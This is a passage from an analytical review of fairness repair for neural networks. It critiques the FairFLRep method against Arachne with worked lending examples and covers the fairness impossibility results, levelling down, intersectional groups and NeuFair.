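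A likely explanation is that they counted a correct prediction as the favourable outcome here. The DI of the VGG16 model would then be 70 ÷ 72, which is 0.03 away from 1, and SPD would be the accuracy gap. If they also treated each gender as the positive class for its own members, the true-positive-rate gap would be the accuracy gap too. The measures would then offer little independent evidence.

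This uncertainty affects some of the main evidence against Arachne, including the LeNet-5 results for gender on FairFace and CelebA and the DI values of 0.24 to 0.4. It doesn't affect accuracy by group, which has a clear meaning whatever the label is, or the other 13 experiments, where the label and the protected attribute differ. The losses for age on CelebA and for race on COMPAS and MEPS come from those experiments.

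### What kind of repair did the study test?

Openja and colleagues gave Arachne only the disadvantaged group's mistakes as negative inputs, so they tested a repair meant to help that group, although its fitness function didn't measure the gap between groups. Their results don't show what happens when a developer repairs a model for accuracy without considering groups. In ordinary use, the negative inputs would include mistakes about everyone, and most would usually concern the larger group.

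Such a repair can overcorrect and leave the previously advantaged group with worse results than the other, as in the earlier examples. The plots show only the size of each gap, so a reversed gap can look the same as one that widened in the original direction.

A repair can also do what the developer asked and still get a worse fairness score. Suppose Arachne receives the minority's mistakes from the lending model and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong approvals. Minority accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and the false-positive-rate gap disappears. But the model now approves only 90 of the 200 minority applicants (45%), while it still approves 50% of the majority. DI falls from 1 to 0.9, which a study using DI would record as a loss of fairness.

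It is also unclear which version of Arachne the team ran. Their description of its localisation fits the version Sohn and colleagues published in 2019, as do the particle swarm optimisation settings they take from the Arachne paper. But they say they followed the original paper's guidelines for fairness repair, and only the 2022 version includes a fairness repair. The forward impact formula they adopt in FairFLRep also comes from the 2022 version.

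Only the 2022 version uses alpha to balance correcting wrong predictions against breaking correct ones. Sohn and colleagues found that an alpha of 2 worked better for their gender classifier than the default of 10, and they suspect this is because the classifier has only two classes.

All the models in the larger study have two classes, and Openja and colleagues give no value for alpha in their description of the set-up. If they ran the 2022 version with the default, the search would have accepted many new mistakes in the advantaged group to gain a few corrections in the disadvantaged one. Some of the wider gaps could then come from a poor choice of alpha rather than a general weakness of accuracy-based repair.

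The study also compares only two groups at a time. For example, it could miss a patch that narrows the gap between women and men but makes the model worse for Black women. Sohn and colleagues' test on LFW has the same limitation because they broke down the results by gender alone.

### Editing facts in language models

Researchers have also found uneven side effects from editing language models. Developers can change a fact a language model has learned, such as where a person was born, by editing some of its weights. Like repair, this aims to correct one behaviour and leave the rest alone, although most editing methods calculate the new weights directly instead of searching for them.

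In *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues tested whether such edits affect a model's knowledge about different groups of people. Editing lowered the models' confidence about the attributes of Asian, African and South American people. Edits to a person's place of birth, citizenship or gender were especially likely to damage unrelated knowledge, such as the person's field of work. The edited models also produced more sexist and xenophobic text, though the text still seemed coherent.

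This supports the general concern that a narrow change to a network can harm some groups more than others. But confidence in facts about people is different from the accuracy of decisions about them, so the size of these effects can't be compared with the gaps in the classifiers above.

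## How does a search that aims at fairness work, and what does it cost?

FairFLRep keeps Arachne's two stages, localisation and search. It scores each weight separately on the disadvantaged and the advantaged group during localisation, then ranks patches during search only by the size of the gap between the two groups. Openja and colleagues found that it nearly always left models fairer than Arachne did, by the measure that guided its search, but less accurate in more than half of the comparisons.

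### Measuring bias in the repair data

FairFLRep has two versions of localisation. The simpler one is for models whose label is also the protected attribute, such as a gender classifier checked for fairness between genders. It divides the repair data into four parts, by group (disadvantaged or advantaged) and by whether the prediction was correct. It then calculates W_neg, which measures how unevenly the mistakes fall on the two groups, and W_pos, which does the same for the correct predictions.

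Openja's team illustrate this with a gender classifier and ten people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 3 | 1 |
| Correctly classified | 2 | 4 |

Half of the people are women, and the classifier gets 40% of all the people wrong. If its mistakes had nothing to do with gender, misclassified women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the data. They actually make up 0.3. FairFLRep divides the expected share by the observed one to get what the team call a cost, here 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67. The cost for misclassified men is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. The measure of bias in the mistakes is then

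W_neg = men's cost ÷ women's cost = 2 ÷ 0.67 = 3.

For correct predictions, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for each gender. The cost is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 for women and 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 for men. This time the women's cost goes on top:

W_pos = women's cost ÷ men's cost = 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2.

W_neg simplifies to the women's error rate divided by the men's (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3), and W_pos simplifies to the men's accuracy divided by the women's (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). Both equal 1 when the model is equally accurate for the two groups.

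W_neg can be unstable when the model makes few mistakes about the advantaged group. If the classifier had misclassified one more man, W_neg would fall from 3 to 1.5. If it had classified every man correctly, W_neg would be undefined. Real repair datasets contain far more than ten people, but an accurate model may still make only a handful of mistakes about one group.

### Scoring the weights

FairFLRep next measures the gradient loss and forward impact of every weight in the last layer, separately on each of the four parts of the data. As in Arachne, it uses a random sample of correct predictions, equal in number to the mistakes. For each of the two measures it calculates

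score = W_neg × D_neg ÷ (1 + A_neg) − W_pos × D_pos ÷ (1 + A_pos).

D stands for the weight's gradient loss or forward impact on the disadvantaged group, and A for the same quantity on the advantaged group. The label "neg" marks wrong predictions, and "pos" marks correct ones. The table below applies the formula to four weights with invented gradient losses. It uses W_neg = 3 and W_pos = 2 from the example, with women as the disadvantaged group.

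| Weight | Women's mistakes | Men's mistakes | Women's correct predictions | Men's correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| L | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| M | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| N | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

All four weights matter equally for the mistakes about women. L scores lower than K because it also matters for the mistakes about men. Changing L might correct mistakes about both groups, which would improve accuracy but could leave the gap between them unchanged. M scores lower than K because the correct predictions about women depend on it, so changing it could make some of those predictions wrong.

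N differs from M only in that correct predictions about men depend heavily on it, which raises its score from 2 to 5. Openja and colleagues say that weights with a high impact on the advantaged group should score low. Their formula lowers a weight's score for a high impact on that group's mistakes, but raises it for a high impact on the group's correct predictions. FairFLRep therefore protects correct predictions about the disadvantaged group, but may favour weights whose change would harm the advantaged group.

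After computing both scores for every weight, FairFLRep keeps the weights on the Pareto front, as Arachne does. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not change which weights are on the front, so only the ratio between W_neg and W_pos affects the selection. In the ten-person example the ratio is 3 to 2, so mistakes get 1.5 times the emphasis they would have in a model without a gap.

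The other version of localisation is for models that predict something other than the protected attribute, as in 13 of the 21 experiments. It divides the data by true label and group. For the lending model, the four parts would be qualified and unqualified applicants from the minority and the majority. The formula has the same form, with the label the model predicts less accurately in the first term and the other label in the second.

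One odd feature of this version is that the team's definitions put only correct predictions into the four parts. If the program follows these definitions, the gradient losses come from inputs the model already gets right, where they are often small, and the scores don't measure which weights are responsible for the model's mistakes.

Second, the numbers that replace W_neg and W_pos mix accuracy with how common each label is in each group. Suppose again that only 60 of the 200 minority applicants are qualified, and the model approves 48 of them. These correct approvals make up 24% of all minority applicants, compared with 45% of all majority applicants. FairFLRep would calculate a bias of 45 ÷ 24 = 1.9 for qualified applicants. But the model's accuracy for qualified applicants is 80% in the minority and 90% in the majority, a ratio of 1.1.

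### A search with one criterion

FairFLRep searches for new weight values with particle swarm optimisation, using the settings from the 2019 version of Arachne. The team chose this algorithm because it needs relatively little computation. They say that differential evolution or a genetic algorithm could replace it.

The fitness function is the main difference from Arachne. The developer picks one fairness measure: SPD, DI, the true-positive-rate gap or the false-positive-rate gap. For each particle, FairFLRep then

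- puts the candidate weights into the network
- runs the network on the repair data
- works out which group is now disadvantaged
- calculates the chosen measure.

The search ranks patches only by the size of the gap, and smaller is better. It doesn't consider accuracy, even to choose between equally fair patches. A particle replaces its best position with a new one if the new gap is smaller or the same, so a less accurate patch can replace a more accurate one.

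Arachne's search rewards every correction and every correct answer it preserves. FairFLRep rewards a correction only if it narrows the gap between groups and penalises a new mistake only if it widens that gap.

### Results against Arachne and retraining

Openja and colleagues compared the test results of 30 FairFLRep runs with those of 30 runs of each other method, for every experiment and every fairness measure. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if it was statistically significant and had at least a small effect size, and as a tie otherwise. The table gives FairFLRep's results against Arachne.

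| Data | Fairness: won / tied / lost | Accuracy: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender as label and protected attribute | 29 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 3 / 19 |
| Faces, race or age as protected attribute | 23 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 3 / 11 |
| Tables | 26 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 16 |
| All | 78 / 3 / 3 | 20 / 18 / 46 |

(For the tables, the team's text mentions only 10 accuracy losses, but their detailed results list 16.)

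The fairness results are strong and hold for both kinds of data. FairFLRep's three losses were all on CelebA, where the original models were already reasonably fair. But the comparison favours FairFLRep, because each result is scored with the same measure that guided its search, while Arachne's search used none of these measures. The 84 comparisons also come from only 12 trained models, so they provide much less evidence than 84 independent tests would.

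The accuracy results vary widely by dataset. On UTKFace and LFW, FairFLRep was less accurate than Arachne in all 24 comparisons. On CelebA it was more accurate in 11 and tied in five. On the tabular datasets, it was less accurate in all eight comparisons on COMPAS and tied in all eight on Adult. The team describe LFW and UTKFace as highly biased, so a plausible explanation is that accuracy suffers most when the search has a large gap between groups to close. The CelebA models had smaller gaps, so the search may have changed them less and done less damage to their accuracy.

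These counts don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose, because the effect size measures only how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. The effect would count as large whether all 30 FairFLRep runs were 0.2 or 10 percentage points less accurate than all 30 Arachne runs. Most of the reported differences are large in this sense, partly because FairFLRep's results vary little between runs. The accuracies appear mainly in plots.

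FairFLRep could also have lost to Arachne on accuracy without making the original model less accurate, because Arachne raised overall accuracy in some cases. The team didn't test either method's accuracy against that of the unrepaired models. They write that FairFLRep maintains or improves accuracy on all the face datasets, but elsewhere that it "tends to sacrifice some accuracy".

The trade-off is clearer when FairFLRep is compared with retraining on LIMI's discriminatory cases. FairFLRep was fairer in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, but it was less accurate in 22 and tied in two. On this evidence, a developer who cares most about overall accuracy would prefer retraining, although the retrained models often had wider accuracy gaps between groups than the originals.

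None of the competing methods was an established technique for reducing group gaps. The team acknowledge leaving out adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second network cannot recover the protected attribute from it, and regularisation, which adds a fairness penalty to the training loss. They also didn't try giving each group its own cutoff for a positive prediction.

### Does fair localisation matter?

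FairFLRep changes both stages of Arachne, so its advantage could come from either. To separate their effects, Openja and colleagues built two hybrids that use FairFLRep's search. FairArachne combines it with Arachne's localisation, and FairMOON combines it with MOON's spectrum-based localisation. The table compares FairFLRep with both hybrids.

| Compared with | Data | Fairness: won / tied / lost | Accuracy: won / tied / lost |
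|---|---|---|---|
| FairArachne | Faces, gender | 7 / 23 / 2 | 4 / 26 / 2 |
| | Faces, race or age | 11 / 11 / 2 | 12 / 8 / 4 |
| | Tables | 18 / 9 / 1 | 6 / 12 / 10 |
| FairMOON | Faces, gender | 21 / 7 / 4 | 7 / 7 / 18 |
| | Faces, race or age | 15 / 5 / 4 | 10 / 6 / 8 |
| | Tables | 17 / 9 / 2 | 4 / 10 / 14 |

(Some totals printed in the paper don't add up, so these figures come from its individual results. For example, the paper gives 7 fairness ties with FairArachne on tables instead of 9, and 15 fairness wins over FairMOON for gender on faces instead of 21.)

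The team conclude that a repair should consider fairness in both stages, but their results for gender on faces barely support this. With VGG16, FairFLRep and FairArachne tied on fairness in all 16 comparisons, so every win and loss came from the much smaller LeNet-5. The new fitness function appears to account for most of FairFLRep's advantage over Arachne on these data, since also replacing Arachne's localisation made little further difference.

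Fair localisation mattered more for age groups on CelebA, where FairFLRep was both fairer and more accurate than FairArachne in all eight comparisons. FairArachne had left the CelebA models less fair than the originals on every measure. For race on FairFace, the two methods tied on fairness in all eight comparisons. On tabular data, FairFLRep was usually fairer, but it lost on accuracy more often than it won.

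FairArachne, like Arachne in this study, used only the disadvantaged group's mistakes as negative inputs, so the comparison tests FairFLRep's new scoring formulas against a simpler way of targeting the same group. It may therefore understate the value of considering groups during localisation. Testing whether targeting the group matters at all would require a version of Arachne's localisation that used mistakes from all groups.

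A test with randomly chosen weights, like the one Sohn and colleagues ran for Arachne, would also help, because a search that has to reduce only one number might not depend much on starting with the right weights.

FairMOON was less consistent than FairFLRep. It was sometimes fairer than FairFLRep on FairFace with VGG16, but it made the LeNet-5 model on the same dataset much less fair than before repair, especially in false-positive rates. FairMOON was more accurate than FairFLRep in 40 of 84 comparisons and less accurate in 21, even though both methods use the same fitness function. The choice of which weights to change can therefore affect accuracy considerably, even when the search does not optimize for accuracy.

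### Last layer or deeper layers?

FairFLRep normally changes only weights in the last layer. This keeps the search small, and those weights affect the prediction most directly. But the last layer combines the outputs of the neurons before it, so if those outputs are the same for a qualified and an unqualified applicant, no last-layer patch can separate the two. A patch to an earlier layer could change those outputs.

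To see whether this matters, Openja and colleagues also ran FairFLRep on intermediate layers. On faces, the deeper repairs brought little benefit:

- With LeNet-5, repairing the last layer was about as good or better for fairness. On LFW it was clearly better on all four measures, but slightly less accurate.
- With VGG16 and gender as the protected attribute, deeper repair was slightly fairer on some measures for UTKFace and FairFace. Last-layer repair did better on CelebA and LFW.
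- With race or age as the protected attribute, last-layer repair was generally as fair or fairer, and the two were about equally accurate.

Deeper repair did somewhat better on tabular data. It sometimes produced slightly fairer networks on MEPS and COMPAS, and sometimes more accurate ones on MEPS and Student. The team suggest that the benefit depends on the number of features. A network that uses many features may spread the relevant information over several layers, so changing only the last layer can't remove the bias. MEPS has 40 features and Student has 28, compared with nine for Adult and six for COMPAS.

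That explanation fits the accuracy results better than the fairness results, since COMPAS has the fewest features but was one of the two datasets where deeper repair sometimes improved fairness. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of the number of features from the effects of other differences between them. The team compared the two depths by looking at plots, without significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

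### Run time

Across all the experiments, Arachne took roughly three to nine times as long as FairFLRep. On FairFace with VGG16, for example, an average repair took 41 minutes 18 seconds with Arachne and 7 minutes 15 seconds with FairFLRep.

| Data and model | FairFLRep | FairArachne | FairMOON | Arachne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, VGG16 | 7 min 15 s | 7 min 15 s | 20 min 22 s | 41 min 18 s |
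| CelebA, VGG16 | 4 min 50 s | 4 min 34 s | 26 min 56 s | 14 min 29 s |
| LFW, LeNet-5 | 2 min 58 s | 2 min 48 s | 5 min 2 s | 15 min 58 s |
| COMPAS, race | 2 min 1 s | 2 min 8 s | 5 min 25 s | 17 min 48 s |

FairFLRep and FairArachne take about the same time, so the new localisation adds almost no running time. FairMOON is slower because it has to analyse which neurons are active on each input. Retraining with LIMI's cases took 43 seconds on COMPAS, but nearly 16 minutes on MEPS with race as the protected attribute.

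The saving comes from a shorter search. Openja and colleagues report that FairFLRep typically needs about 12 generations, while Arachne often needs 50 or more. They attribute the difference to the fitness function, since maximising accuracy takes more exploration than reducing a gap between groups.

This speed may have a downside. The search stops after ten generations without improvement, so if a whole run lasts 12 generations, FairFLRep usually finds its best patch in about the second. The gap between two groups is a single number, and some of 100 random candidates are likely to bring it close to zero by chance. Because the gap is so easy to reduce, a small gap after repair doesn't show how the patch reduced it.

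### Making the better-served group worse off

A patch can close a gap by improving the model for the disadvantaged group or by making it worse for the advantaged group. FairFLRep's fitness function gives both the same score. For example, if a developer repairs the lending model using the true-positive-rate gap as the measure, all three patches in the table have perfect fitness.

| | Qualified majority approved | Qualified minority approved | Gap | Overall accuracy |
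|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 88% |
| Approve 10 more qualified minority applicants | 90% | 90% | 0 | 89% |
| Refuse 40 more qualified majority applicants | 80% | 80% | 0 | 84% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

Refusing 40 more qualified majority applicants helps nobody in the minority. A model that approves everyone ignores the applications, yet it also brings SPD and the false-positive-rate gap to 0 and DI to 1, and it is perfectly fair by all four measures.

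Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that this is a widespread problem in fairness research. Researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, with as little loss of accuracy as possible, and many methods meet that definition by reducing performance for the better-served group or for everyone. The paper cites 2022 work by Zietlow and colleagues that found the same effect in computer vision.

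They object first that levelling down is wasteful, because an alternative exists that is better for one group and no worse for the other. They also object that it can stigmatise the people it is meant to help, weaken solidarity between groups, fail to show equal concern for everyone, and use up an opportunity to improve the disadvantaged group's position.

The strength of the objection depends on what fairness is for. In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), Binns asks whether it should mean giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimising harm to the least advantaged. Someone who wants to minimise harm has no reason to accept the patch that refuses 40 more majority applicants, but someone who values equality for its own sake can say that the patch is better in one respect, though still worse overall. Levelling down can also help the disadvantaged group when people compete for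 a fixed number of places, because each refusal frees a place for someone else. This doesn't happen when a classifier judges each person separately.

FairFLRep was more accurate than Arachne in 20 of the 56 comparisons on faces. This partly answers the objection, because such a result would be unlikely if FairFLRep usually reached parity by making its models much less accurate. One likely reason for the result is that FairFLRep changes only a few weights in the last layer, so the network keeps most of what it learned. The team also report that accuracy became more balanced between groups without a large loss overall.

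The evidence is weaker for tabular data, where FairFLRep was never more accurate than Arachne. High overall accuracy is also less reassuring there, because if three-quarters of the people in a dataset have the same label, a model that always predicts that label is 75% accurate.

Milder levelling down is harder to rule out. The VGG16 gender classifier was 70% accurate for women and 72% for men after repair, but the paper's text doesn't give its accuracies before repair. If it started at 65% for women and 75% for men, the repair raised accuracy for women by five points and lowered it for men by three. If it started at 70% and 85%, the repair lowered accuracy for men by 13 points without helping women.

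With the same fitness function, FairArachne made LeNet-5 fairer on LFW but noticeably less accurate. FairFLRep was more accurate than FairArachne on that model whichever measure guided the search, but less fair by SPD and DI. FairFLRep's localisation may have prevented some of the loss of accuracy, but nothing in the search itself discouraged it.

Including accuracy in the fitness function would not fully solve the problem. Arachne's fitness function includes it, and the repair of the LFW gender classifier by Sohn and colleagues still levelled down to a large extent.

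Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose setting minimum rates for each group instead of requiring equal ones. A developer could require the lending model to approve at least 85% of qualified applicants in each group. The patch that approves 10 more minority applicants would pass, and the one that refuses 40 more majority applicants would fail. A model that approves everyone would also pass, so the developer would need another minimum for the share of unqualified applicants it refuses.

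## Which measure of fairness should a repair aim at?

A developer using FairFLRep must pick one measure of fairness, and the search then ranks patches by that measure alone. The choice matters most when the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. In one version of the lending model, 400 of the 800 majority applicants are qualified, but only 60 of the 200 minority applicants are. The table shows three ways the model could treat the two groups equally.

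| | Qualified, approved | Unqualified, approved | Approval rate | Share of approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 360 of 400 (90%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50% | 90% |
| Minority, equal error rates | 54 of 60 (90%) | 14 of 140 (10%) | 34% | 79% |
| Minority, equally reliable approvals | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 140 (4%) | 30% | 90% |
| Minority, equal approval rates | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 140 (29%) | 50% | 60% |

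Each way of treating the minority meets one standard and fails the other two. To equalize approval rates, for example, the lender would have to approve at least 40 unqualified minority applicants, because only 60 are qualified.

### What the impossibility results prove

No patch could meet all three standards here. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that links the error rates to the reliability of positive predictions:

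false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × true-positive rate.

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct, as in the table's last column. For the majority, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 10%. For the minority, with the same PPV and true-positive rate, it gives 0.43 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 4.3%. Two groups with the same PPV but different base rates therefore cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the model makes no false-positive errors.

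Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's makers replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose scores were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

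Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
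- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model can predict every outcome with certainty. A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of truly positive people and x that of truly negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

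x × (1 − p) ÷ p = 1 − y.

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both equations can hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. This result applies however a developer produces the scores, so it still holds after a repair changes a network's weights.

### What a repair can still achieve

A repair can still narrow several gaps at once, although these results limit the outcomes it can reach. In the earlier version of this example, the model approved 48 of the 60 qualified minority applicants and 28 of the 140 unqualified ones. A patch that reaches the "equal error rates" row of the table closes both error-rate gaps. It also raises the share of approved minority applicants who repay from 63% to 79%, closer to the majority's 90%. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that all the gaps can be close to zero only if the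 base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Neither theorem directly covers the four measures that FairFLRep can use, because none of the four concerns calibration or predictive value. A simpler conflict matters more here. A group's approval rate is p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, then

SPD = (p₀ − p₁) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate),

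where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates of the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. In the example, SPD is (0.3 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.16. The same patch that closed the error-rate gaps therefore widened the gap in approval rates, from 12 percentage points to 16. The perfect repair described earlier would widen it further. The only way to close all the gaps when base rates differ is to approve qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which makes the model useless.

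### Repairing for one measure and scoring another

Openja and colleagues tested how well a repair aimed at one measure carries over to the others. In each of their 21 experiments, they ran FairFLRep with each of the four measures, then scored the repaired models on the other three and compared each score with that of the repair aimed at that measure. A loss for SPD on the true-positive-rate gap, for example, means that repairing for SPD left a wider gap than repairing for the true-positive-rate gap did. The gap may still have been narrower than before the repair.

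| Measure the repair aimed at | Faces, gender: won / tied / lost | Faces, race or age: won / tied / lost | Tables: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 3 / 18 / 3 | 2 / 13 / 3 | 1 / 20 / 0 |
| DI | 3 / 18 / 3 | 3 / 12 / 3 | 0 / 19 / 2 |
| True-positive-rate gap | 2 / 20 / 2 | 8 / 7 / 3 | 1 / 9 / 11 |
| False-positive-rate gap | 3 / 17 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 13 | 1 / 17 / 3 |

(These counts come from the paper's individual results, because some of its totals are wrong. For example, its text gives the true-positive-rate repair 16 ties on tables, which would make 28 comparisons when there were only 21.)

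SPD and DI were almost interchangeable. When the team repaired for one and scored the other, the result was a tie in 40 of 42 comparisons, as expected, because both measures are calculated from the same two rates. The two error-rate measures tied in all 16 comparisons where gender was both the label and the protected attribute, but the team may have computed the same accuracy gap for both measures in those cases. They tied in only 10 of the other 26 comparisons.

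For race and age on faces, the true-positive-rate repair carried over best, but it was less accurate than the other repairs in 7 of 18 comparisons and never more accurate. The team attribute its success to the measure's "broader scope", since they say it covers both kinds of error. But they earlier define the measure by true-positive rates alone, so this explanation holds only if their program computed a different measure.

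The false-positive-rate repair did worst on these data, losing on SPD in four of six experiments and on DI in four. The team conclude that repairing for false positives often worsens SPD and DI, but on tables it never lost on SPD and lost on DI in only two of seven experiments. They also describe DI as more volatile than SPD on faces, although the two have nearly identical records.

On tabular data, SPD and DI carried over best, and the true-positive-rate repair lost about half of its comparisons. The team suggest that simple comparisons of outcomes suit structured data with few features. However, all 11 losses came from the three experiments on race and the one on the Student data, and none came from the experiments on gender with Adult, COMPAS and MEPS. Small samples could be part of the reason, since a true-positive rate is calculated only from a group's truly positive members. In the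 lending example, one decision changes the minority's approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, but its true-positive rate by 1.7. Accuracy differed little. The true-positive-rate repair was more accurate in two comparisons and tied in 19, though the paper's text reports no wins.

Openja and colleagues interpret many of these results as trade-offs between measures, but in a trade-off each repair would do best on its own measure, and that often didn't happen. For race on UTKFace, the repair aimed at the false-positive-rate gap left that gap wider than any of the other three repairs did, with both networks. For gender on FairFace with VGG16, the two error-rate repairs beat the SPD and DI repairs on all four measures. In such cases, the patch more likely closed the chosen gap on the repair data but not on the test data.

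The two error-rate measures traded off against each other in some cases. For race on FairFace with VGG16, and for age on CelebA with both networks, each repair did better than the other on the measure it targeted.

### Harms and labels

The experiment cannot show which measure is right, because a repair that carries over well may still target the wrong harm. In lending, a qualified applicant who is refused loses a loan they would have repaid. A developer concerned about this would aim to reduce the true-positive-rate gap. If the main concern is people taking on debts they can't repay, the false-positive-rate gap matters more.

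In criminal justice, a positive prediction is usually a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive can bring harsher treatment for someone who would not. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty than low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the penalties were one year and three years, and the false-positive rates were 40% and 20%, such people in the group with the higher rate would serve 0.4 years more on average. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high-risk score can be a benefit and the same gap may favour the group it would otherwise harm.

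SPD and DI make sense when the aim is to share out opportunities. Chouldechova considers equal rates suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law or an institution's goals may call for them. She finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending. They would also be a poor target for medical diagnosis when a disease is more common in one group, because equal rates of positive diagnoses would mean missing cases in that group or giving false diagnoses in the other.

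Label quality also matters, because error-rate measures are calculated from labels as if they were the truth, and labels often record something other than the outcome of interest. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, describe reoffending as future arrest. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the labels exaggerate that group's reoffending, and a repair that equalises error rates will preserve the exaggeration. SPD and DI don't depend on labels, so using them to score patches avoids this problem. FairFLRep would still need labels for localisation, so bad labels could lead it to change the wrong weights.

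A developer could run four FairFLRep repairs, one aimed at each measure, and compare the results on all four measures and on each group's accuracy. The four repairs would take about half an hour in total, even on the slowest set-up that Openja and colleagues report. The developer could then check the chosen repair on fresh data.

### Several attributes and intersecting groups

Comparing only two groups at a time can miss harm to a particular combination of groups. Suppose a lender has 100 qualified applicants in each of four groups and approves 90 white women, 90 Black men, 60 white men and 60 Black women. It approves 75% of the applicants of each gender and 75% of those of each race. A repair for gender or for race would have no true-positive-rate gap to close, although the rates for the four groups differ by up to 30 points.

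Reducing one gap can also widen another. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) tested existing methods on one attribute at a time and found that they sometimes reduced fairness for another attribute. One of the methods, Fair-SMOTE, balances the training data for one attribute, which can leave the data less balanced for another. The problem was less common when the two attributes were more positively correlated, since helping a group defined by one then tends to help the corresponding group defined by the other.

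Most recent work on combinations of attributes concerns training rather than repair. *MIFair* (2026) adds a fairness penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The method handles several attributes together, and it reduced bias with limited loss of accuracy in networks for tabular data and images.

*APFEx* (2025) compares training for several attributes separately with training for their intersections. On the Adult dataset, the separate approach left an error-rate gap of 3.9 percentage points, while the intersectional versions reduced it to zero. A gap of exactly zero can be misleading, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also has no gaps. On the Heart dataset, one version had no gap in error rates or approval rates but was only 57.6% accurate. The results on another dataset are more convincing, with gaps of 0.6 and 2.5 points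 at 84.9% accuracy.

Openja and colleagues leave intersecting groups to future work. It would be easy to change FairFLRep's fitness function so that it scores a patch by the widest gap between any two of these groups. The localisation step would need new formulas, because the current ones compare one disadvantaged group with one advantaged group.

A shortage of data would be a harder problem. Three attributes with two values each already make eight groups. If half of the lending model's 60 qualified minority applicants were women, a single decision would change the true-positive rate for minority women by 3.3 percentage points. A search that tries thousands of patches could easily find one that closes a gap between groups this small by chance.

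## How do other repair methods handle accuracy and fairness together?

FairFLRep ranks patches by a single gap between groups and ignores accuracy. Most other fairness repairs consider both. Some limit how much accuracy a repair may lose, while others combine unfairness and lost accuracy into one weighted score. The methods also differ in which parts of a model they change and how they define unfairness.

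Some repair methods target both accuracy and fairness in models other than neural networks. In *Search-based Automatic Repair for Fairness and Accuracy in Decision-making Software*, Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for changes to simpler, classical models that would improve both at the same time.

### Switching off neurons

*NEUFAIR* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) repairs trained networks by switching off some of their hidden neurons. This has the same effect as setting all of those neurons' outgoing weights to zero, so the search only covers which neurons to keep.

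NeuFair's main search method is simulated annealing. It starts with a random set of neurons switched off, then repeatedly switches one neuron on or off. It keeps any change that lowers the objective function, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with probability e^(−increase ÷ temperature). The temperature falls during the search. If a change raises the objective function by 0.02, the search accepts it 67% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 but only 14% of the time at 0.01. Accepting some worse changes early on helps the search avoid getting stuck in a local minimum.

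The cost combines fairness with a limit on lost performance:

cost = gap + (3 × original gap, if F1 falls below 98% of its original value).

The gap is the larger of the true-positive-rate gap and the false-positive-rate gap. F1 measures how well a model identifies positive cases:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The lending model has an F1 of 0.88, so the limit would be 0.862. Approving everyone would lower F1 to 0.67, and the penalty would rule it out. But milder levelling down would pass. If a repair refused eight more qualified majority applicants and approved eight more unqualified ones, both error-rate gaps would shrink from 10 points to 8, and F1 would be 0.864, just above the limit.

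Dasu and colleagues tested NeuFair on five tabular datasets of personal records. They ran each test ten times, training a new network on a new split of the data for each run, so unlike FairFLRep's, the results don't depend on a single trained model. The table shows average results on test data.

| Data and attribute | Gap, before → after (points) | F1, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
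| Adult, sex | 11.6 → 7.3 | 0.667 → 0.652 | 85.1% → 84.9% |
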